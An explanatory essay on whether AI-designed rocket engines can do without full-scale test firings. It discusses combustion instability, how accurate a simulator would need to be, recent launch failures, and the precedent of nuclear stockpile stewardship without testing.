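An aerospike has a ring-shaped chamber, and its exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports that the company chose not to risk firing its first aerospike again and planned to cut it in half for inspection. The 20-kilonewton aerospike reached its full chamber pressure of about 50 atmospheres, but start-up problems limited it to a single burn, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. Kayser says that every engine worked, and all of them did ignite and run, but problems kept these two aerospikes from running again.

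*LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports that going from specification to first firing took under three weeks, and that the measured temperatures and pressures fell within the expected ranges. None of these accounts mentions a bomb test, a damp time or a stability forecast.

The smooth burns are weak evidence against spontaneous instability. By the rule of three, the first engine's 15.5 seconds of firing rule out only rates above about one instability every five seconds. The burns provide no evidence about triggered instability. The lunar module's ascent engine had about 16 kilonewtons of thrust, slightly less than the methane engines in the table, and it became unstable as soon as Bell set off a bomb in it.

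Larger engines will be a harder test. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use the 200-kilonewton aerospike, announced in March that the engine was complete and would fire later in the year. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* describes a single continuous 289-hour print. By early December neither company appeared to have announced a firing. For the 2,000-kilonewton engine, 3D ADEPT Media's *LEAP71’s most ambitious rocket engine is here* reports a large printed part, which is a manufacturing achievement but not a test of combustion.

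The injector for that engine is to be 60 centimetres across. The simple formula for the first tangential mode gives about 1,200 hertz at that width, compared with about 8,700 hertz for methane in a chamber 8 centimetres wide. The small engines may never have exposed their flames to a wave with as low a frequency as the one that could destroy the large engine. LEAP 71 expects to run hundreds, if not thousands, of tests over four years, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*. Many will be tests of parts or small engines, but the campaign could rival Project First in number of tests.

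### AI at the launch companies

Prometheus, a much larger company, raised $12 billion in June 2026 to build what it calls an "artificial general engineer". It is led by Jeff Bezos, who founded the rocket company Blue Origin, and former Google executive Vik Bajaj. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) quotes Bezos saying that a jet engine with 10% more thrust can take ten years to develop, and that Prometheus' tools should make such development at least ten times faster. Bezos called Blue Origin a "case study" for a Prometheus customer, though the two companies have no corporate ties.

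Prometheus has not said how it trains its system, but it has acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to learn from. SpaceX may be better placed because it has its own records. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, told employees in August 2026 that the company would train its Grok AI on the "sum total" of its information. SpaceX has not specified which data it will include. If it includes pressure records from Raptor firings, especially failed ones, Grok could learn from an archive that no university has.

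Neither company has published an engine or a stability forecast produced by its AI. SpaceX and Blue Origin still test their engines by firing them. In May 2026, before the first flight of SpaceX's Raptor 3, the engineer and YouTuber Scott Manley told Michigan Public's *A trillion dollar question* (2026) that even after extensive testing, nobody knew how the engine would perform in flight.

### The case for dropping the firings

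Researchers can list the reasons today's simulations go wrong, and AI could work on each of them without firing a full-size engine. An AI system could improve a subgrid model by running direct simulations of small regions, such as the lip of one injector, training the model on the results and testing it on regions left out of the training data. Chemists can calculate missing reaction rates from quantum mechanics. AI systems could also write dozens of numerical schemes for the boundary between liquid oxygen and hot gas, and discard those that produce false sound waves.

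Computing power is growing too. Hong gives SpaceX's AI computing capacity as about 1.4 gigawatts, with a target of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If each chip and its cooling take 1.4 kilowatts, the present capacity would run a million chips. The earlier estimate for one bomb-test simulation in a chamber a metre wide was 10,000 graphics processors for three and a half months, so a million could run 100 such simulations side by side, enough to try ten designs with ten disturbances each. But many AI chips are slow at the high-precision arithmetic that flow solvers use, and SpaceX bought its chips for other work. Still, a calculation that was out of reach for any design team a few years ago would now be possible, though very expensive.

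AI designers could also check their models with small, cheap firings. The Exploration Company, a European start-up, tested a subscale version of the pre-burner for its Storm engine, the small combustor whose gas drives the pumps. It fired the pre-burner ten times at DLR's Lampoldshausen site, for 588 seconds in total. According to ESA (2026), combustion was stable and the tests validated the company's injector design models, including at conditions beyond the normal operating range. An AI system could plan such a series so that each firing distinguishes between two rival explanations.

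Perhaps the best argument for doing without full-scale firings is that designers may not need accurate predictions. The M-1's engineers could not calculate exactly when their engine would screech, but they chose a design stable enough that they did not need to. An AI designer could search a huge number of injectors, baffles and cavities for the ones with the widest stability margins.

Firings are also weaker evidence than they seem. If we count only passes and failures, an engine that has recovered from 14 bombs could still fail to recover from almost one in five. If a simulator had a long record of correct predictions, its forecast might be stronger evidence than a short series of firings. The simulator could also cover disturbances that engineers would not risk creating in a real engine.

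Doing without full-scale firings would also save time. Engineers at the 2024 Noyron test told TCT Magazine of engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. With the longest wait, designing the engine ten times faster would save less than two months out of twenty.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

Suppose one candidate design in ten is stable. Engineers who choose candidates at random will have to fire ten, on average, to find a stable one. Now suppose they first screen the candidates with a simulator that is right 90% of the time, for stable and unstable designs alike. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 stable designs will pass, and so will 90 of the 900 unstable ones. Half of the designs that pass are stable, so the engineers will have to fire only two, on average.

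| Simulator's accuracy | Share of approved designs that are stable | Average number of designs fired to find a stable one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 2 |
| 99% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 1.01 |

Improving predictions from guesses to 90% accuracy cuts the number of designs that engineers build and fire from ten to two. Further improvements can remove at most one more, because engineers still fire the last design to confirm that it is stable. That confirmation may take many firings at different pressures and mixtures.

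Without full-scale firings, engineers would have to rely on the simulator alone. At 99% accuracy, one in 12 of the designs it predicts to be stable would be unstable. To reduce this to one in 1,000, the simulator could misclassify only about one in every 9,000 unstable designs. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low error rate would require it to classify about 27,000 unstable designs without a mistake. By comparison, the whole F-1 programme ran about 3,200 full-scale tests.

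Far fewer of the approved designs will be unstable if designers avoid risky candidates from the start. If nine candidates in ten are stable, a simulator with 99% accuracy approves only about one unstable design for every 900 it approves in total. Showing that it catches 99% of unstable designs would take tests of about 300 such designs, which a large programme of small combustors could provide. The hard part would then be showing that a simulator that works on small combustors works equally well on large engines.

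These calculations also treat the simulator's mistakes as independent, but one wrong assumption about how jets break into drops could affect a whole family of injectors. If engineers fired one approved design and found it unstable, the next five might be unstable for the same reason.

### Searching for a wide margin

A designer with a fast simulator can compare many designs instead of building the first one the simulator approves. Suppose the candidates' growth rates average +128 per second and typically differ from that average by 100 per second. As before, about one in ten is stable. The simulator is poor, with errors that are also typically 100 per second. The designer simulates 1,000 candidates and builds the one with the lowest predicted growth rate.

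On average, the chosen design will have a predicted growth rate of about −330 per second and a true rate of about −100. It has about a 9% chance of being unstable, so even a simulator this inaccurate could raise the chance of success at the first firing from one in ten to about nine in ten. If the simulator's typical error were 50 per second, the chance of instability would fall to about one in 1,000.

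These invented figures show why a broad search is attractive and why its results need checking. The predicted margin in the first case is more than three times the true one. Searching for the best prediction favours designs whose predicted margin is too high, and this effect grows with the number of candidates the designer tries.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the simulator underestimated every growth rate by 200 per second, it would still rank the candidates correctly. But the 2017 simulations of BKD got the effect of hydrogen temperature backwards. A search over hydrogen temperatures with that simulator would have led to the unstable condition, and running more simulations would not have helped.

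The widest stability margin may also reduce performance, as it often did on the F-1. An AI designer would have to balance the two, and a customer who wanted the most efficient engine would push the design back towards the stability boundary, where small errors change whether the engine is predicted to be stable.

### Can intelligence replace experiment?

People who build engines with software seem to think that AI designers can't do without full-scale firings, at least for now. "If you test enough rockets, you'll have a model that works," Kayser told TCT Magazine before the first firing. Max Crawford-Collins of the Sheffield team said an engineer could spend five years reading articles, or run a test and find out. Kayser later said that firings supply data "that can only be obtained in the real world". His company sells fast design, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate the need for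 test stands. But he is describing a program that follows rules, and a far more intelligent designer might need less data.

Juniper and Sujith, who study the theory of these oscillations, also want more experiments. An AI system could run the automated experiments they propose, but the series would still end with tests on something close to the engine.

Better reasoning might have saved time on the F-1. In 1962 the project's advisers disagreed about whether the oscillation was even acoustic, and a better reasoner with the same records might have settled some of those arguments quickly. It might also have suggested larger fuel holes sooner, since results from small motors at Princeton already favored them. An AI designer today would start with everything the F-1's engineers learned. But those engineers also lacked information. For example, nobody had measured which drop sizes survived in the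 chamber's moving gas, and several different answers were consistent with what the advisers knew.

Suppose that 1,024 explanations of a flame's behaviour are equally plausible, and that each calls for a different injector. If a firing shows only whether the engine was stable, the best-chosen test can rule out half of the explanations, so finding the right one takes ten firings. If each firing also gave a damp time that reliably fell into one of 32 ranges, two firings could be enough. A superhuman designer could come much closer to these minimums than Rocketdyne did. To go below them, it would need information from another source, such as a simulation accurate enough to rule out explanations by itself.

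Real damp times vary too much for one firing to distinguish 32 ranges. But high-speed pressure records and films contain far more than a single damp time, and an AI system might find information in them that people have missed. Much of the savings from AI may therefore come from learning more from each firing. The remaining question is whether the information in a full-size firing is available anywhere else.

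### What a drawing leaves out

A simulation normally uses the engine's intended shape, which differs slightly from the shape of the engine on the stand. Noyron's first engine had cooling channels only 0.8 millimetres wide at their narrowest. Before firing it, engineers put the chamber in an ultrasonic bath, and specks of metal left over from machining floated out. They then ran a cold-flow test, which sends fluid through the engine without lighting it. The flow was only 0.583 kilograms per second at a pressure of 24 atmospheres, compared with 0.67 in the model. Minutes later, a second test gave 0.654 at just 15 atmospheres.

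The engineers suspected that the first run had cleaned out the channels and that rough printed surfaces explained the unexpected pressure loss. LEAP 71 decided to change the channels in later designs. Even a perfect flow solver would have mispredicted the pressure loss if its user had entered smooth, clean channels.

Engineers found this problem without any flame, which suggests that fewer acceptance firings might be needed. They could scan every engine, measure the flow through its injector and put the actual dimensions into a simulation. Changes during a burn would be harder to catch this way. Hannum and colleagues' engine, for example, became unstable after a baffle burned back. Predicting that would require simulating the metal's erosion as well as the gas flow.

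Rare triggers are a problem for both methods. Engineers can simulate any disturbance they specify, and an AI system could specify millions, but a firing occasionally produces one that nobody had thought of. Bomb tests of the F-1, for example, revealed resurging that came from fuel on the chamber wall. A simulation without that liquid film would not have shown the surges, however many bombs it included.

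The most serious difficulty may be moving to new conditions, because trends can reverse. Recessed oxygen tubes helped the J-2 on hydrogen but not BKD on methane. An AI system that had learned only from the J-2 would have wrongly recommended recessing the tubes in BKD, and its success with hydrogen would have made that advice more convincing. A good AI designer would notice that methane lay outside its data, but it would then have to choose between firing the engine and trusting physics that nobody had checked with methane.

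### Faults outside the flame

Firings also test everything else in an engine. On 28 May 2026, Blue Origin lit the engines of a New Glenn rocket on its launch pad to rehearse for a launch planned for early June. The rocket exploded and damaged the company's only orbital launch site. In August, chief executive Dave Limp traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the seven BE-4 engines, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). Recovered hardware confirmed this.

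Neither the development tests nor New Glenn's three earlier flights had revealed the fault. The engineers tested components and complete engines extensively to understand it, then designed a small change to the valve that they could fit to existing engines. An LES of the BE-4's combustion chamber would probably not have helped, because such simulations usually replace everything upstream of the injectors with a fixed inflow. An AI system could simulate the valve separately, but the simulation would need to include whatever wear, contamination or movement caused the failure.

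The explosion is also an argument for firing engines where a failure would do less damage. The launch-pad rehearsal found the fault before the flight, but it destroyed the rocket and led to months of repairs. New Glenn was still grounded in early December. Lausson (2026) reports in *1 004 secondes de feu* that Blue Origin ran the rocket's upper-stage engine on the ground at that time for 1,004 seconds without a break. Blue Origin was still doing long engine tests even though Bezos offers it as a model customer for AI engineering.

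An engine with no faults can still fail if the rocket does not supply its propellant properly. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, which uses two BE-4s, lifted off on 15 November 2026 and produced too little thrust. The first stage separated at too low an altitude and speed for the second stage to make up the difference, and the rocket failed to deliver 40 satellites to orbit. A preliminary review of the flight data attributed the failure to an inadequate supply of fuel to the engines and found no fault in the engines themselves, according to Xinhua's *Preliminary review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly* (2026). The root cause was still under investigation, according to Wall's *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (2026).

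Neither company has linked its failure to combustion instability. The two cases weaken the argument for dropping firings once a flame simulator is accurate enough, because the simulator would replace only part of what a firing checks. The Vulcan failure, like the Ariane 5 failure in 2001, also shows that firing an engine on a test stand with a good fuel supply cannot reveal a fault in the rocket's own supply.

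### Nuclear weapons after the last test

Nuclear weapons provide the strongest precedent for replacing full-scale tests. The United States stopped nuclear testing after its 1,054th test, Divider, on 23 September 1992 (Grant, *Bridging Divider*, 2021). Since 1995 its weapons laboratories have maintained the stockpile with powerful computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Twenty years later, officials said they understood the weapons better than they had during the testing era (Physics Today, *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success*, 2015).

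A nuclear explosion involves turbulence, extreme pressures and materials that are hard to measure, so this success is evidence that simulation can replace full-scale tests. Older weapons codes contained adjustable numbers that designers could set only by comparing the code's results with a real explosion. The laboratories have since used better physics to remove some of these numbers. Designers can also run hundreds of calculations to find which uncertainties matter most, then choose small experiments to reduce them, and an AI engine designer might do much the same.

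The laboratories still depend on past nuclear tests. They check new codes against re-analysed data from those tests and keep new designs close to the ones tested. The W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, is the best example. According to the Department of Energy (2023), it will need no further nuclear testing, and all of its key nuclear components will come from designs already deployed or tested. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing the nuclear part, describes it as combining previously tested components with modern materials and manufacturing. By the Department of Energy's (2024) definition, such a programme must be based on previously tested designs and components.

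Weapons designers were sometimes greatly surprised when they went beyond their data. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a bomb expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. More computing would not have corrected that assumption. A Johns Hopkins APL report on whether to resume nuclear testing gives a history of such surprises and the arguments on both sides.

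Fusion research provides a more recent warning against relying on simulations. According to a National Academies review, weapons codes also proved valuable for designing the tiny fuel capsules that lasers compress in fusion experiments. But at the National Ignition Facility in California, capsules that researchers had expected to ignite, based on simulations, did not do so by the 2012 deadline. It took ten more years of experiments before a capsule first released more energy than the lasers had delivered, in December 2022. Although the codes were backed by a thousand nuclear tests, the physics of a capsule was different enough to make their forecasts wrong.

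Project First alone included about twice as many firings as there have been US nuclear tests, but about nine tenths of them used nearly the same injection pattern, so the rocket engineers' archive is less varied than its size suggests. Weapons laboratories came to rely on simulations because their government had stopped the tests, and nobody has since checked those simulations with a nuclear explosion. An engine company can still check a forecast with a firing, which costs little compared with losing a rocket.

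A rule like the W93's would let a company skip much of the full-scale testing for an engine much like those it had already fired, with the same propellants, a similar injector and a chamber of about the same width. That could cover many upgrades, and AI could help work out how far a design can change before the old data no longer apply. LEAP 71's 2,000-kilonewton engine would not qualify, because the largest Noyron engine with a reported firing has a hundredth of its thrust.
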